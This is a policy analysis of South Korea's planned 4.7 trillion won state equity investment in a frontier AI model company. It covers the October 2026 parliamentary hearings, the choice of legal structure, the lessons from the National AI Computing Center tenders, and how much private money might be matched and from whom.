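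Lawmakers do not seem to have used the budget to set terms for the project. 김 mentioned no conditions on its money when reporting the final budget. Most of the public argument was about the fund as a whole. If the National Assembly Budget Office, which analyses spending for lawmakers, or the science committee published a separate assessment of the Frontier item, newspapers do not seem to have covered it. That is unfortunate, because a debate about a 201.5 trillion won fund leaves little time for an item that makes up about 2% of it.

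### The October hearings

Park Jeong-ha questioned the project itself most closely, at the science committee's annual audit of the ministry. On 6 October he asked who had decided to put 4.6 trillion won into equity, and where and how. Bae answered the first part, saying that he had proposed the project himself and had discussed it with the budget authorities and the presidential office, as 서 reported.

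The rest of Bae's answer was weaker. He said that the project was still at the "ideation" stage and that officials had not yet written up the minutes of some meetings, although the cabinet had approved the money five weeks earlier. Somebody must have decided to buy shares by then. It is normal to work out a programme's details after budgeting for it, but this decision was more than a detail. When Park asked again for the papers, Bae said he would have to consult the other ministries and the presidential office.

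The committee questioned Bae on the subject again on 23 October, through the morning and the afternoon, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보*. Bae denied that the president had ordered the project, and said he had not heard the president's reaction directly. He now said that the ministry had kept minutes of only some discussions, and had handed over everything it had officially recorded. Park complained that he had not received even the internal document that normally starts a project.

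Park also wanted the draft budget of 29 May. Bae replied that the budget authorities opposed releasing it because no government had given the Assembly such a draft before. He said he could not easily overrule them, but that Park's office was welcome to read the draft. This offer is reasonable, but it helps only Park's office.

The draft could answer some questions about how the plan changed. The ministry sent it about two weeks before it finished consulting companies and experts, and more than a month before the presidential office announced the fund. On 2 July the ministry still said nothing was settled, in response to a report that the government would use chip tax revenue to spend 5 trillion won and acquire 10,000 GPUs (Edaily's *과기부 “5조원·GPU 1만개는 너무 앞선 얘기…프론티어 AI 위해 선택과 집중 필요* (2026)). The report proved nearly right. In the budget coverage of 1 September, 서 still expected the project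 to follow on from the Foundation model project. The first reports of equity came a week later.

If the May draft was for a grant to the two finalists, it would support Bae's account that the ministry later changed the plan to avoid favouritism. If it was already for equity, his explanation would look like one the ministry devised afterwards. The missing minutes matter for the same reason, because for now the public has only Bae's word for why the state is buying shares. Their absence does not show that anyone acted improperly, and a hurried ministry could easily have failed to keep them.

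Besides asking for records, Park said the government had budgeted about 4 trillion won on the basis of three pages of material, and questioned whether the project was meant to provide jobs for the government's political allies. 송 (2026), in *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문*, reports that he called it a possible "AI Daejang-dong". Daejang-dong is a property development in Seongnam that began when President Lee Jae-myung was the city's mayor, and private partners of a city-owned corporation made enormous profits from it. Lee has denied wrongdoing.

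Park offered this as a suspicion, and the reported remarks contain no evidence for it. But the comparison points to a difference between equity and grants. An equity deal may create a company with board seats and require officials to divide future profits between the state and private partners, while a grant does neither. A limited record of how the government designed the deal is therefore a bigger problem than it would be for a grant.

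### The case for and against the fund

The Democratic Party calls the fund a reservoir that will steady public finances, while the People Power Party calls it a reservoir for getting around the Assembly (신, 2026, *미래대응기금 두고 여야 충돌…“재정 안정화 저수지” vs “편법 저수지”*). The parties disagree less about AI than these descriptions suggest. Lim Lee-ja, a People Power Party lawmaker, told the budget committee on 24 August that she did not object to bold investment in AI and advanced industry, but worried that the fund would become pocket money for the government, an extra budget it could dip into at any time. Some Democratic Party members at the meeting also asked for firm parliamentary control (박, 2026, *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 “국회 통제 필요”*).

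Supporters have a good argument that temporary revenue should go to temporary spending. Park Myung-ho, an economist at Hongik University, told the August forum that the government should avoid using such revenue for welfare and other commitments that recur every year. He would spend it on infrastructure that supports growth and keep some for a crisis. A one-time share purchase fits this advice better than a permanent child allowance does. The Assembly also acted in line with this advice when it moved several family benefits, including a child allowance, from the fund to the general budget.

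Lee Sang-min of the Center for Fiscal Reform warned at the same forum that the fund rewards officials for underestimating revenue, since they will then have more to put into it. This is a fair objection to the use of excess revenue, but most of the money for 2027 comes from the trend measure, and a deliberately low forecast would not change the trend.

The objection about debt is harder to answer. 박 (2026), in *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"*, collected economists' reactions to the final deal. Hwang Sung-hyun of Incheon National University said the basic flaw was that the state was increasing its debt while building up a huge reserve. Kim Woo-cheol of the University of Seoul thought the new power to repay bonds made little sense, because the state would borrow to fill the fund and then use the fund to repay the debt. Others defended the deal as a sensible compromise that paid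 for economic change and gave the Assembly more control.

Hong Woo-hyung of Dongguk University said the government was borrowing to invest in shares and putting taxpayers' money into risky assets. He was criticising the whole fund, but the description fits the Frontier project quite well. The project's 4.7 trillion won is too small to matter much to a national debt of about 1,510 trillion won, but using it to repay bonds would bring a guaranteed saving of about 140 billion won a year, at an assumed interest rate of 3%. The shares would have to earn at least that much to match it financially, and the government would have to justify any shortfall by the value of having a Korean model.

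The fund may also stop receiving new money soon. According to 임, the National Assembly Budget Office expects domestic tax revenue to exceed its long-term trend in 2027 and 2028 but not in 2029 or 2030. This would not affect the money for 2027. The reserve could also pay for about three more years of projects at the 2027 level if the government did not need it for anything else. But the government probably will, since it also wants to use the reserve to cover falls in tax revenue and already plans to move 5 trillion won to the public housing fund.

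This matters for the Frontier project because one purchase of chips will not keep a company near the frontier for long. A company that buys its GPUs in 2027 might want new ones by 2029 or 2030, when the Budget Office expects the extra revenue to stop. The state would then have to draw on the reserve, find the money in the ordinary budget or let other investors pay for the next round.

Demand for AI is a major reason Korean chipmakers are paying so much tax. If that demand falls, the fund would lose income, and its shares in an AI company would probably lose value in the same year. An AI company is therefore an odd investment for a fund that is supposed to protect the budget against a downturn in chips.

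## Choosing who receives the money and through which company

With the budget and the fund law passed, the science ministry has to decide who will build the model and which legal entity will take the money and own the result. It has to choose a legal entity because an equity investment normally needs a company that can issue shares, whereas a grant can go to a university or a loose team of companies, as it did in the Foundation model project.

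### Three forms of investment

The ministry could buy new shares in an existing developer, such as SK Telecom or Upstage. It could support a consortium, whose members divide the work by contract but remain separate companies. Or it could set up an SPC with private investors.

The table shows who would normally own what. The contracts could change almost any entry, and the ministry has published no terms. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

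| | Existing developer | Consortium | New SPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | The developer owns them | The member that buys them owns them | The SPC owns them |
| Training data | The developer owns or licenses it | Each member keeps its own and licenses it to the others | The SPC buys or licenses it, partly from its own shareholders |
| Model weights | The developer owns them | The lead company owns them, or several members do jointly | The SPC owns them |
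| Staff contracts | No change | No change; people keep their employers | The SPC hires staff or borrows them from shareholders |
| Developer's other business | The state shares in its profits and losses | Stays outside, unless that member issues the shares | Stays outside |

Buying into an existing developer would be quickest, because the engineers already work there. But the state would also be buying part of the company's other businesses. SK Telecom's main business is a mobile network, so its shares are mostly a claim on profits from phone service, and those profits could hide whatever the model earned or lost. LG AI Research has no shares to sell unless LG turns it into a company, because LG created it in 2020 as a unit of the group's management institute. Upstage, a startup, is closer to a pure AI developer, but 4.7 trillion won would probably buy most of it.

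A contract could require the developer to keep separate accounts for the project's money and GPUs. That would help with supervision, but if the developer went bankrupt because of another part of its business, its creditors might still be able to claim the GPUs.

The consortium is the most familiar arrangement, since the Foundation model teams already work this way, but it suits grants better than equity. An unincorporated consortium has no shares, so the state would have to invest in the lead company or spread its money over several members. Investing in the lead company would amount to buying into an existing developer that has partners. Spreading the money would leave the state with stakes in several companies, none of which might own the whole model. If the members owned the weights jointly, each might also need the others' consent to license or sell them.

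An SPC makes it clearest who owns what, and the state and private investors can pay the same price for their shares. But it starts with no engineers, no earlier model and no building for its chips. One of its shareholders has to supply all of these, and would have to persuade its best researchers to move to a company that might close after a few years. If the shareholder only lends them, they will eventually return with what they have learned and may work on a competing model.

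This drawback is more serious for a startup. SK Telecom could move its model team into an SPC and still have its phone business, but Upstage or Motif would have little left. An SPC may therefore favour large companies even if the rules treat all applicants alike.

The owner of the GPUs decides who can use them. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should reserve some of its GPUs for small companies and university laboratories, and publish the rules early. The government can do this fairly easily with chips it owns or rents, but if the chips belong to a company with private shareholders, the ministry would need to write the reservation into the contract before it invests.

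### What the ministry has decided

The ministry had not chosen a form when Bae testified on 23 October, and the press has reported no decision since. According to 안, Ryu said at the October briefing that people had naturally assumed there would be an SPC because the money was equity. The ministry was still considering which company might act as the "anchor" and how others would join it.

An SPC still looks like the most likely form. An anchor company and its partners could apply as a consortium and form an SPC only if they won, which is how the ministry handled its National AI Computing Center. In 2025 Kim Kyung-man, a director general at the ministry, described an SPC as the plan it had been considering longest for that centre, according to the business outlet Bizhankook.

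### Who can apply, and what the finalists get

Ryu says the competition should be open to large companies and to startups with good technology, including those that did not take part in the Foundation model project. This would presumably let the eliminated teams (Naver Cloud, NC AI and Motif) try again.

The two finalists of the older contest can join the frontier AI program only by applying to the new competition, which Jie reported and Bae later confirmed, and winning it, or perhaps as a partner in a winning group. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) makes it sound as if they could simply opt in, because it mentions incentives for "finalists that join the frontier AI program".

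Ryu said the finalists had built up expectations and trust in government policy, and that the ministry was considering an incentive or some priority for them. He added that the incentive should not distort how the ministry allocates its resources, and that the ministry would have to consider whether it was fair to an outside company with better technology (이).

In the August evaluation, only 4.8 points out of 100 separated first place from last. If the Frontier project used a similar scale and the applicants were equally close, a five-point bonus for finalists could put the weakest of them ahead of the strongest outsider.

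The argument from expectations is also fairly weak. The finalists will still get the last round of support under the older project, and the ministry never publicly promised them 4.7 trillion won. A better reason to favour them is that the older project's judges have tested them several times, which provides evidence about their work. But then the ministry should give credit for results rather than for being a finalist, and Motif's benchmark scores should count too. Ryu said the ministry was considering how to reflect earlier achievements, so it may do something like this.

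Choi Dong-won, the ministry's AI infrastructure official, said that taking part in the older contest would not be enough to justify choosing a company, and that the ministry was looking for the structure that would use the money most effectively. This seems sensible, but it could conflict with the promise to startups. The Foundation model project judged mostly models and plans, whereas an equity investor must also consider whether the applicant can attract other investors, manage a very large chip purchase and stay in business. A small company with an excellent model may do badly on all of these. 김 reports a related worry in the industry, that a government in a hurry for results will concentrate its money on big organisations and push capable small companies aside.

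The number of winners is also undecided, although one seems likely because the ministry wants to concentrate its resources and officials speak of an anchor company in the singular. Two winners would get about 5,000 GPUs each, still five times what a Foundation model team has now.

If a finalist wins, the ministry will also have to decide what to do about the support it gives that company under the older project, since a company with 10,000 new GPUs would have little need for another 1,000 on loan. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, whom Lee interviewed, warned against paying twice for datasets and other resources, and suggested the government consider upgrading existing models.

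### Applying before the older contest ends

The published objection to a December call comes from the contest judge who spoke to 이. None of the three remaining teams seems to have complained publicly, which is unsurprising while the ministry is still evaluating their work.

The overlapping schedules create practical difficulties. A team would have to write an application for a multitrillion-won company, and possibly find investors for it, in the same weeks that it finishes the model that decides its place in the older contest. Investors and partners would have to commit to a team without knowing whether it will be a finalist, and so whether it will get any credit. One of the three teams will then publicly lose the older contest while its application is still under review.

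The ministry could avoid much of this by keeping applications open until after the February result. Its last call for the computing centre ran for about six weeks. A call of that length opening in mid-December would close at the end of January, just as the teams hand in their models. A later deadline would be fairer, but it would make a February selection almost impossible.

### The National AI Computing Center

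The ministry has already set up one AI company with private shareholders. The National AI Computing Center is a large data centre that will give Korean companies, universities and research institutes access to AI chips. On 15 April 2025, several ministries issued a joint plan to find partners by May, finish the review by August, form a special purpose company (SPC) by October and open the centre by 2027.

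The tender for private partners closed on 30 May 2025 with no applicants. *National AI Computing Center Project Fails to Attract Bidders in First Tender*, asiae.co.kr's report of that day, put the project at up to 2.5 trillion won. The three mobile carriers, Kakao and Naver had attended the briefing for applicants, according to asiae.co.kr's *National AI Computing Center Re-announced Until 13th*. The ministry reopened the tender on the same terms until 13 June and again received no applications.

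Two of the terms drew most of the blame. The public side would hold 51% of the SPC, asiae.co.kr reported, although the state would contribute at most 200 billion won and private companies would have to provide the rest. The private shareholders would also have to buy the public shares, with interest, if the SPC was liquidated. asiae.co.kr's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* calls this a put option, a right to make someone else buy what you own.

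Together, these terms gave the state most of the control and very little of the risk. Suppose the state paid 200 billion won for its 51% and private companies paid about 192 billion for the other 49%. If the SPC failed with no assets left, the companies would lose their investment and owe the state another 200 billion won plus interest, even if the state had used its majority to force the decision that caused the failure.

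Companies may also have stayed away because of the presidential election. The first tender closed four days before the vote, and the second closed ten days after it. An industry source told asiae.co.kr that some companies preferred to wait until the new government was in place and they knew its AI policy.

In September 2025 the ministry reopened bidding after cutting the public stake to below 30% and dropping the put option and a requirement to install Korean-made AI chips, according to asiae.co.kr's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*. A group led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, was the only applicant when the call closed on 21 October, and it offered a site in Haenam, in the far southwest of the country, according to asiae.co.kr's *Samsung SDS Consortium to Build "National AI Computing Center" in Haenam*.

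The new terms probably prompted the bid, since the companies had complained about the old ones and the bid came soon after the ministry changed them. But the ministry changed several terms together, and by October the new government had been in office for more than four months, so it is hard to say whether removing the put option alone would have been enough.

### What has happened to the centre since

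The ministry first evaluated the group's technical and business plans. Policy lenders including the KDB then carried out a financial review, as Digital Today reported. The ministry named the group its preferred negotiating partner in March 2026, according to MLex's *Samsung SDS consortium closes in on South Korea AI computing center deal* (2026), a summary of the official statement. The group had applied in October 2025, which 한 (2026), in *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 ‘AI 수도’ 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공*, gives instead as the date of the ministry's choice.

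In June 2026 the government, the state-backed National Growth Fund and the Samsung SDS group formed the SPC, named the Korea AI Computing Center (KOACC). It began building in Haenam on 3 August (서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*).

| Step | Plan of April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Partners apply | By May 2025 | One group, by 21 October 2025 |
| Review ends | By August 2025 | March 2026 |
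| SPC formed | By October 2025 | June 2026 |
| Work begins | November 2025 | August 2026 |
| Centre opens | By 2027 | Planned for 2028 |

KOACC plans to have 15,000 advanced AI chips by 2028, and will offer some computing from an existing Samsung SDS data centre in 2027. 한 gives the total cost as 2.4065 trillion won. 박 (2026) gives 2.5 trillion in *'AI 고속도로' 깐다…삼성SDS 주도 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 착공*, which is probably the upper limit from the original tender. Public investors hold 29% of KOACC's initial capital of 400 billion won, according to *The state is paying for AI: what does the public own*, although the ministry does not seem to have published the split itself.

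Even the number of chips is not fixed. A ministry official told mt.co.kr (2026) that 15,000 was a target from the original plan, and that the ministry chose a joint company partly to respond to changes in demand. The group based its bid on Nvidia's B200, but KOACC can buy other models. At the price in the Frontier budget, 15,000 Vera Rubin GPUs would cost about 5.8 trillion won, more than twice the centre's total budget, so KOACC will probably have to buy cheaper chips or fewer of them.

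### Lessons for the Frontier project

After the ministry offered terms that a company would accept, it took about six months to choose a partner and about nine months in total to form the SPC, even though it had only one application to review. At that pace, a Frontier call in mid-December 2026 would lead to a selection in June 2027 and a new company in September. The ministry has more experience now and may be quicker, but selecting an SPC's founders in February and starting work soon afterwards looks very optimistic. Buying shares in an existing developer would save the time needed to form a company, but the financial review would still take time.

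An open call does not guarantee competition. In the call for the centre, Naver Cloud, Kakao and KT joined Samsung SDS instead of bidding against it. If Korea's large technology companies do the same for the Frontier project, the rules on startups and finalists will matter much less, because the ministry will have only one group to negotiate with and a budget it is under pressure to spend. Requiring every group to include a startup might then protect small companies better than their right to apply alone.

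The ministry would also be unwise to bring back the put option, which would make private investors in the Frontier project guarantee 4.7 trillion won of public money. That is more than twenty times the most the state was willing to invest in the centre.

The comparison has limits, mainly because a data centre can earn rent. KOACC will sell computing time to many customers and does not depend on any one of them building a successful model. Its building and power supply will still be useful when the first chips are old. Its initial capital is only about a sixth of the total cost, so most of the rest will presumably have to come from loans, which lenders can assess against the expected rent. A model company has no such income at the start, and few banks would lend against a model that may not attract customers.

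The rent is not certain either. The ministry has said it will help KOACC find customers and money early on, which suggests it does not expect demand to appear on its own. Samsung may also have had other reasons to take part. According to 한, the group plans to build data centres worth a total of 17 trillion won on the Haenam development, including the national one. An investor in the Frontier project might have a similar side interest, such as selling it chips or electricity, but Samsung's participation in the centre does not show that anyone would invest for a model's profits alone.

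KOACC and a frontier model project also need different staff. KOACC can hire ordinary data-centre engineers or use those of Samsung SDS, while a frontier model depends on a fairly small number of researchers whom foreign companies also want to hire. If those researchers left, an SPC might be unable to replace them, even if it owned all the project's chips.

However, the Frontier company will also own chips. If its model failed, it could rent out its 10,000 GPUs, as KOACC plans to do, for as long as customers still wanted that generation of chip. Private investors would probably ask for that right in the contract. The ministry might be reluctant to grant it, because a company that can earn a safe income from renting out its chips has less reason to keep using them to train a model.

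## Raising the matching private money

The science ministry wants private investors to invest in the Frontier project alongside the state, but it has not said how much. In 안's record of the October briefing, Ryu said that the state would invest about 5 trillion won and that "corresponding" (*sangeung*) private investment was required. The Korean word suggests a similar amount, but not necessarily an equal one.

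Nam writes that the participating companies will have to provide the matching money. An applicant would then have to bring investors or be able to fund the match alone. This condition is much harder to meet than the one in the Foundation model project, where a team only had to cover its own share of the costs.

### How much "corresponding" means

Ryu's remarks fit best with the state and private investors paying equal sums. If he had expected private investors to pay more than twice as much as the state, he would probably have said so when he defended the goal of coming close to China's best models, because the extra money would have made that goal more believable.

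On 6 October, Park Jeong-ha asked only about the state's 4.6 trillion won, as 서 reported. On 23 October, he cited 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion of private money. Both 서 and 송 then described the project in their own words as worth 16 trillion won, treating the total as settled.

The origin of the 11 trillion won figure is unclear. Park may have found it in the three pages of planning material he complained about, or it may be based on the National AI Computing Center, where the ministry cut the public stake to below 30% after companies refused its first terms. If 4.7 trillion won bought exactly 30% of a new company, the other investors would have to pay about 11 trillion, for a total of about 15.7 trillion, which rounds to 16. This explanation is a guess, but it matches both of Park's numbers.

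The ministry does not seem to have confirmed the 11 trillion won figure. In his reported answers on 23 October, Bae discussed the missing minutes, the draft budget and the form of the investment, but neither accepted nor corrected the figure. The ministry's estimates had also changed during the year. In July, Bae put the investment needed at 3.5 trillion won, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *배경훈 부총리, “프론티어 AI 추진, 3조5000억원 대규모 투자 필요* (2026), but it is unclear whether he was counting private money.

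The possible meanings differ widely, as the table shows. The first row uses the ministry's existing cost-sharing rule for research grants, under which the state pays up to 75% of a small company's costs. Nobody has proposed that rule for the Frontier project.

| Reading | Private money (trillion won) | Total (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Research-grant rule for a small company | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Equal sums | 4.7 | 9.4 |
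| State limited to 30% of the shares | 11.0 | 15.7 |
| Park's figures | 11 | 16 |

The matching ratio will largely determine who can apply. A startup with an excellent model and a rich partner might find investors for 1.6 trillion won. It could hardly raise 11 trillion without becoming a subordinate part of another company, despite the ministry's statements about a fair chance for startups.

The ministry also needs a rule for a shortfall in private money. Suppose it asks for equal sums and private investors offer only 2 trillion won. If it applies the condition strictly, the state can pay only 2 trillion, which at the budgeted price would buy about half of the planned GPUs and no data. If it pays the full 4.7 trillion, the matching condition would have little effect. Because the money is already in the 2027 budget, officials would be tempted to pay in full, or to accept something other than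 cash from investors.

### What could count as a match

Cash is the simplest contribution, because everyone agrees what it is worth and the company can spend it on whatever it lacks. Companies may offer other things:

- Chips they already own
- Space and electricity in their data centres
- The work of their engineers
- Loans

Under the grant system's rules for data suppliers, a large company has to pay only 15% of its own share in cash and can contribute the rest in kind. If the ministry copied that rule, a large company could match 4.7 trillion won with 705 billion won in cash and about 4 trillion won in kind.

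Some in-kind contributions would be useful, since a data centre operator may be able to supply space sooner than the company could build it. But an operator with empty halls could value them at the full market rent even though they were earning nothing, and would then receive as many shares as an investor who paid the same amount in cash.

Chips raise a similar problem because they lose value quickly. SK Telecom already has a cluster of more than 1,000 B200s. If it contributed them, the Frontier company would have to decide whether to value them at what SK Telecom paid or at their current market price. The contribution would also give the company more computing power without adding to Korea's total.

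Korean company law provides some protection. When a shareholder pays for new shares with property, a court-appointed inspector or a licensed appraiser generally has to check its value. A shareholder in an ordinary stock company cannot pay with labour, so a company could not directly earn shares by lending engineers. But these rules apply only when shares are issued, so the ministry could still count free labour or cheap rent towards the matching condition in its own contract.

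Loans are the weakest match because lenders are repaid before shareholders. Suppose the state buys 4.7 trillion won of shares and private companies lend another 4.7 trillion. If the model fails and the company sells its assets for 3 trillion, the lenders take all of it and the state gets nothing. If both sides had bought shares on the same terms, each would have recovered 1.5 trillion.

Even a cash investment can add less private money than it appears to. A company could invest 500 billion won and then receive a 500 billion won contract to house the project's GPUs. It would keep its shares and get its money back as revenue, minus the cost of providing the service. The ministry could limit this by requiring approval from shareholders who have no such contracts, or by not counting a supplier's investment toward the match.

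If the state pays everything in 2027 while private investors pay in yearly instalments, only the investors can stop paying if early results disappoint. If both paid in instalments on the same schedule, the state could stop too, but this would complicate the chip purchase, which has to come near the beginning.

Counting in-kind contributions loosely would undermine the main advantage of matching over a grant. Private investors who risk cash have a reason to check the budget, the researchers and the likely customers, and the state can learn from whether they invest. A company that contributes spare rack space, or expects to earn its money back as a supplier, has much less reason to check.

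### Who might invest

No company seems to have publicly offered a sum. According to Nam, Ryu told reporters that the companies in the Foundation model project had said competing at the frontier would require something like the new project. This shows support for more state spending, but it is little evidence of whether the companies would pay half or more of the cost themselves.

The large business groups are the most likely source of private money. SK and LG each have a team in the older contest, and SK also owns SK hynix, whose memory chips have made it one of the main beneficiaries of the AI boom. Samsung has similar chip profits and already leads the computing centre. Any of them could probably raise several hundred billion won easily, but would find it harder to raise several trillion for a company they do not control.

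They also have other uses for their money. In June the government announced that it would build regional AI data centres with SK, GS, Naver and others (박 (2026), in *[대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트] 정부-SK·GS·네이버, AI 데이터센터 지역별 구축 박차*). The first phase is to reach 8.4 gigawatts by 2029. At roughly 200 kilowatts a rack, the Frontier project's 10,000 GPUs would use less than half a per cent of that. A data centre can earn rent from foreign AI companies as well as Korean ones, so a cautious finance director might prefer it to a share in one Korean model. But companies building this much capacity need tenants, and the Frontier company would be a large one.

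Telecoms companies have steadier income and could plausibly use a Korean model in their customer service and business software. SK Telecom would probably want to be the anchor investor. KT and LG Uplus would then have to decide whether to finance a company led by their main competitor. KT joined the Samsung SDS group for the computing centre, but Samsung does not compete with it for mobile subscribers.

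Pension funds are large enough to supply the money. The National Pension Service alone manages more than 1,000 trillion won, so investing 1 trillion won would take less than 0.1% of its assets. But the money belongs to future pensioners, and the fund's managers would need to expect a return that justified the risk. If the government pressured them to invest for strategic reasons, it would be using pensioners' money for industrial policy.

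One question is whether money from policy funds, such as the National Growth Fund, and from state-owned banks should count as private. If it did, the ministry could meet its own condition largely with public money, and nobody outside the government would have judged the project worth the risk. The KDB would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be reviewing the state's investment while deciding whether to make its own.

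Foreign companies could fill much of the gap, and chip suppliers or cloud companies might have commercial reasons to invest. Ryu said in October that the ministry had not yet seriously considered whether to allow them. The argument for excluding them is based on national security, since a foreign shareholder might want access to the model's weights or a say in who uses it. Non-voting shares would reduce that problem, but a foreign supplier could have influence through its chips even without owning shares.

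### The limits on holding companies

Korean competition law could make it harder for some of the richest groups to invest. Half of Korea's large business groups now have a holding company, whose main business is owning shares in other companies, according to Fair Trade Commission figures reported in 메트로신문's *대기업 지주사 체제 안착… CVC, '데스밸리' 벤처에 1000억 소방수* (2026).

The Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act sets minimum stakes at each level, so that a family cannot control a long chain of companies with little money of its own. These are the general thresholds in the version in force since the end of 2021:

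| Owner | Company it controls | Minimum stake |
|---|---|---|
| Holding company | Subsidiary | 50%, or 30% if listed or a qualifying joint venture |
| Subsidiary | Grandchild company | 50%, or 30% if listed or a qualifying joint venture |
| Grandchild company | Great-grandchild company | 100% |

In the first two rows, lower thresholds of 40% and 20% still apply to many holdings that predate the change, but would not help a new company.

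A joint venture qualifies for the 30% threshold if at least two investors hold substantial stakes and have agreed to restrict transfers of their shares. An SPC for the Frontier project could probably meet that test. SK Telecom is a subsidiary of SK's holding company, so an SPC it controlled would be a grandchild company. With equal public and private money, 30% of the SPC would cost 2.8 trillion won. If the SPC did not qualify, SK Telecom would need 50%, or 4.7 trillion won, and would have to provide the entire private half.

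SK hynix would have a worse problem because it is already a grandchild company. If it controlled the SPC, it would generally have to own all the SPC's shares, which is impossible when the state is a shareholder.

The thresholds apply only to companies within the group. A company normally belongs to a group if the group owns at least 30% and is its largest shareholder, or controls its management in some other way. If the state held half the shares, SK hynix could own 10% without breaking the rule, as long as it left control to others. The holding company itself can own at most 5% of an outside company, unless such holdings are small compared with its stakes in its subsidiaries. An operating company would usually find it easier to invest.

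The law probably would not stop a group from taking a small stake, but it could deter the anchor, because the ministry wants one company to lead and the rules are strictest for whoever has control. The anchor would also have to buy more shares in each later funding round, or its stake might fall below the minimum.

In July, *반도체 투자 위해 지주사 규제 완화…증손회사 50% 특례 '쟁점'* (김, 2026) reported that the government was considering a related exception, which would relax the rule on great-grandchild companies for chips and other national strategic technologies. The plan aimed to let chipmakers put less of their own capital into factories costing tens of trillions of won and raise more from outside investors. The disputed part was a special minimum stake of 50%. AI is on the government's list of strategic technologies, so the change might help SK hynix if lawmakers wrote the exception broadly enough. With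 a 50% minimum, SK hynix would still have to invest at least as much as all other investors combined.

The groups' usual startup investments are also far too small to provide the match. According to 메트로신문, the venture capital arms of 13 holding companies invested a combined 104.8 billion won in young companies, about 2% of what an equal match would require.

### What an investor would gain

In October 유 complained that it was still unclear what companies could expect from taking part. Settling this may be the hardest part of the design, because some of the features that appeal to the public make the project less attractive to investors.

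The basic reward for investors is a rising share price. If they put 9.4 trillion won into a new company and want 10% a year, which is modest for such a risky business, their stake must be worth about 15 trillion won after five years. An investment of 15.7 trillion would have to grow to about 25 trillion. By then the first GPUs will be old, so nearly all of that value would have to come from the model, the staff and the customers.

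A company might accept a lower return if it could use the model in its own business. But if the Frontier company released the weights openly, as the Foundation model project encouraged its teams to do, a competitor that had invested nothing would get the same model as a telecoms company that had invested 1 trillion won. Companies would often do better to wait for the free version, and if they all waited, there would be no private money.

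Keeping the model closed would solve this, but if several Korean companies owned the shares together and had equal access, none of them would gain an advantage over the others. They would also be reluctant to share their best data and researchers with a company partly owned by rivals. LG and SK Telecom have spent more than a year trying to beat each other's models, and the government would now be asking at least one of them to help the other succeed.

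The ministry could offer investors early access to the model, or give each one the exclusive right to sell it in its own industry. Public bodies could also promise to buy the company's services, which would give it some income while it looked for customers. But early access would delay the benefits for everyone else, and exclusive rights would strengthen companies that are already large. Promised purchases could leave public bodies paying for a Korean model when a better one was available.

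The state may also want a large part of any gains. Nam reports that the government chose equity partly so that the public could share in the returns. That is fair if the state takes the same risks as private investors and receives the same return per share. If it asked for a larger return or extra protection against losses, private investors would want to pay less for their shares or would stay away.

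Investing also has less direct rewards. An investor's engineers might learn how to train a model on 10,000 GPUs, which few Koreans have had the chance to do. A company might also value the government's goodwill, and Park's other objection applies here.

### Would companies be free to refuse?

On 23 October Park asked whether raising 11 trillion won from the private sector would burden companies. 이's account also says Park was worried about an excessive investment burden, as well as favouritism. Neither report of the hearing records a direct answer from Bae. He promised to consult the Assembly on the best way to run the project, and said its failure could seriously affect the economy and industry. Companies may take his remark about failure as another reason why refusing to invest would be unwelcome.

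Korean companies have a reason to be wary. In 2015 and 2016, large business groups donated about 77 billion won to two foundations linked to a friend of President Park Geun-hye. When the Constitutional Court removed Park from office in 2017, it found that she had infringed the companies' property rights and their freedom to run their businesses. Investors in the Frontier project would receive shares for their money, but a company pressed into paying more than the shares are worth would in effect be donating the difference.

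The ministry has the means to press companies to invest, though there is no evidence that it has done so. It allocates the radio spectrum that all three mobile carriers depend on, and it is judging LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage in the older contest during the same winter in which it hopes to attract investors. These companies could worry about refusing even if no official threatened them.

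The failed tenders for the computing centre are somewhat reassuring, because companies stayed away even though the ministry had the same powers then. They may find it harder to refuse this time, since the ministry probably needs much more private money.

### Evidence from mixed venture funding

Governments have often invested alongside private venture capital, which buys shares in young companies. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compares thousands of companies across many countries that were funded by private venture capitalists, government-sponsored ones, or both.

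The companies with both government-sponsored and private investors raised more than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only government-sponsored ones. They were also more likely to list on a stock market or find a buyer, mostly because they had more money. Places with more government-sponsored funding had more venture-backed companies and more funding per company. This suggests public money mostly added to private investment instead of replacing it.

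An earlier version of the study, from 2010, is more relevant to the choice of ratio. It found that mixed funding did better than purely private funding when government-sponsored investors supplied a moderate share of the money, but worse when they supplied a large share. The better results came only from funds that governments supported without owning them outright. The pattern remained when the researchers used a statistical method meant to account for the possibility that good companies might simply attract both kinds of investor.

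This favours a smaller state share, closer to Park's 11 trillion won than to an equal match, but only as a rough guide. The study covers many small investments, where one failure hardly matters, and most of the companies needed millions of dollars rather than billions. A good venture fund can lose money on most of its companies and still do well because a few succeed. The Frontier project will probably have one company, so even an accurate average would be a poor guide to its chances.

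Korea's Fund of Funds, which the government set up in 2005, relies more on private judgement than the Frontier project can. It normally puts public money into many separate funds, whose private managers raise the rest and pick the companies. A high ratio of other money to state money in such funds can overstate how much private investment the state money attracted, because some of the other investors are also public institutions and some private investors would have backed the same startups anyway. The same caution will apply to the Frontier project's matching ratio.

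Israel's Yozma programme, which began in 1993, shows how a state can make matching attractive. It put about $80 million into ten venture funds, normally providing up to 40% of each. Private partners could buy out the state's stake within five years for roughly what it had cost plus interest, and most did. They could therefore keep most of the gains if a fund succeeded, while the state shared the loss if it failed. The ministry's first terms for the computing centre were nearly the opposite, requiring private companies to protect the state against losses.

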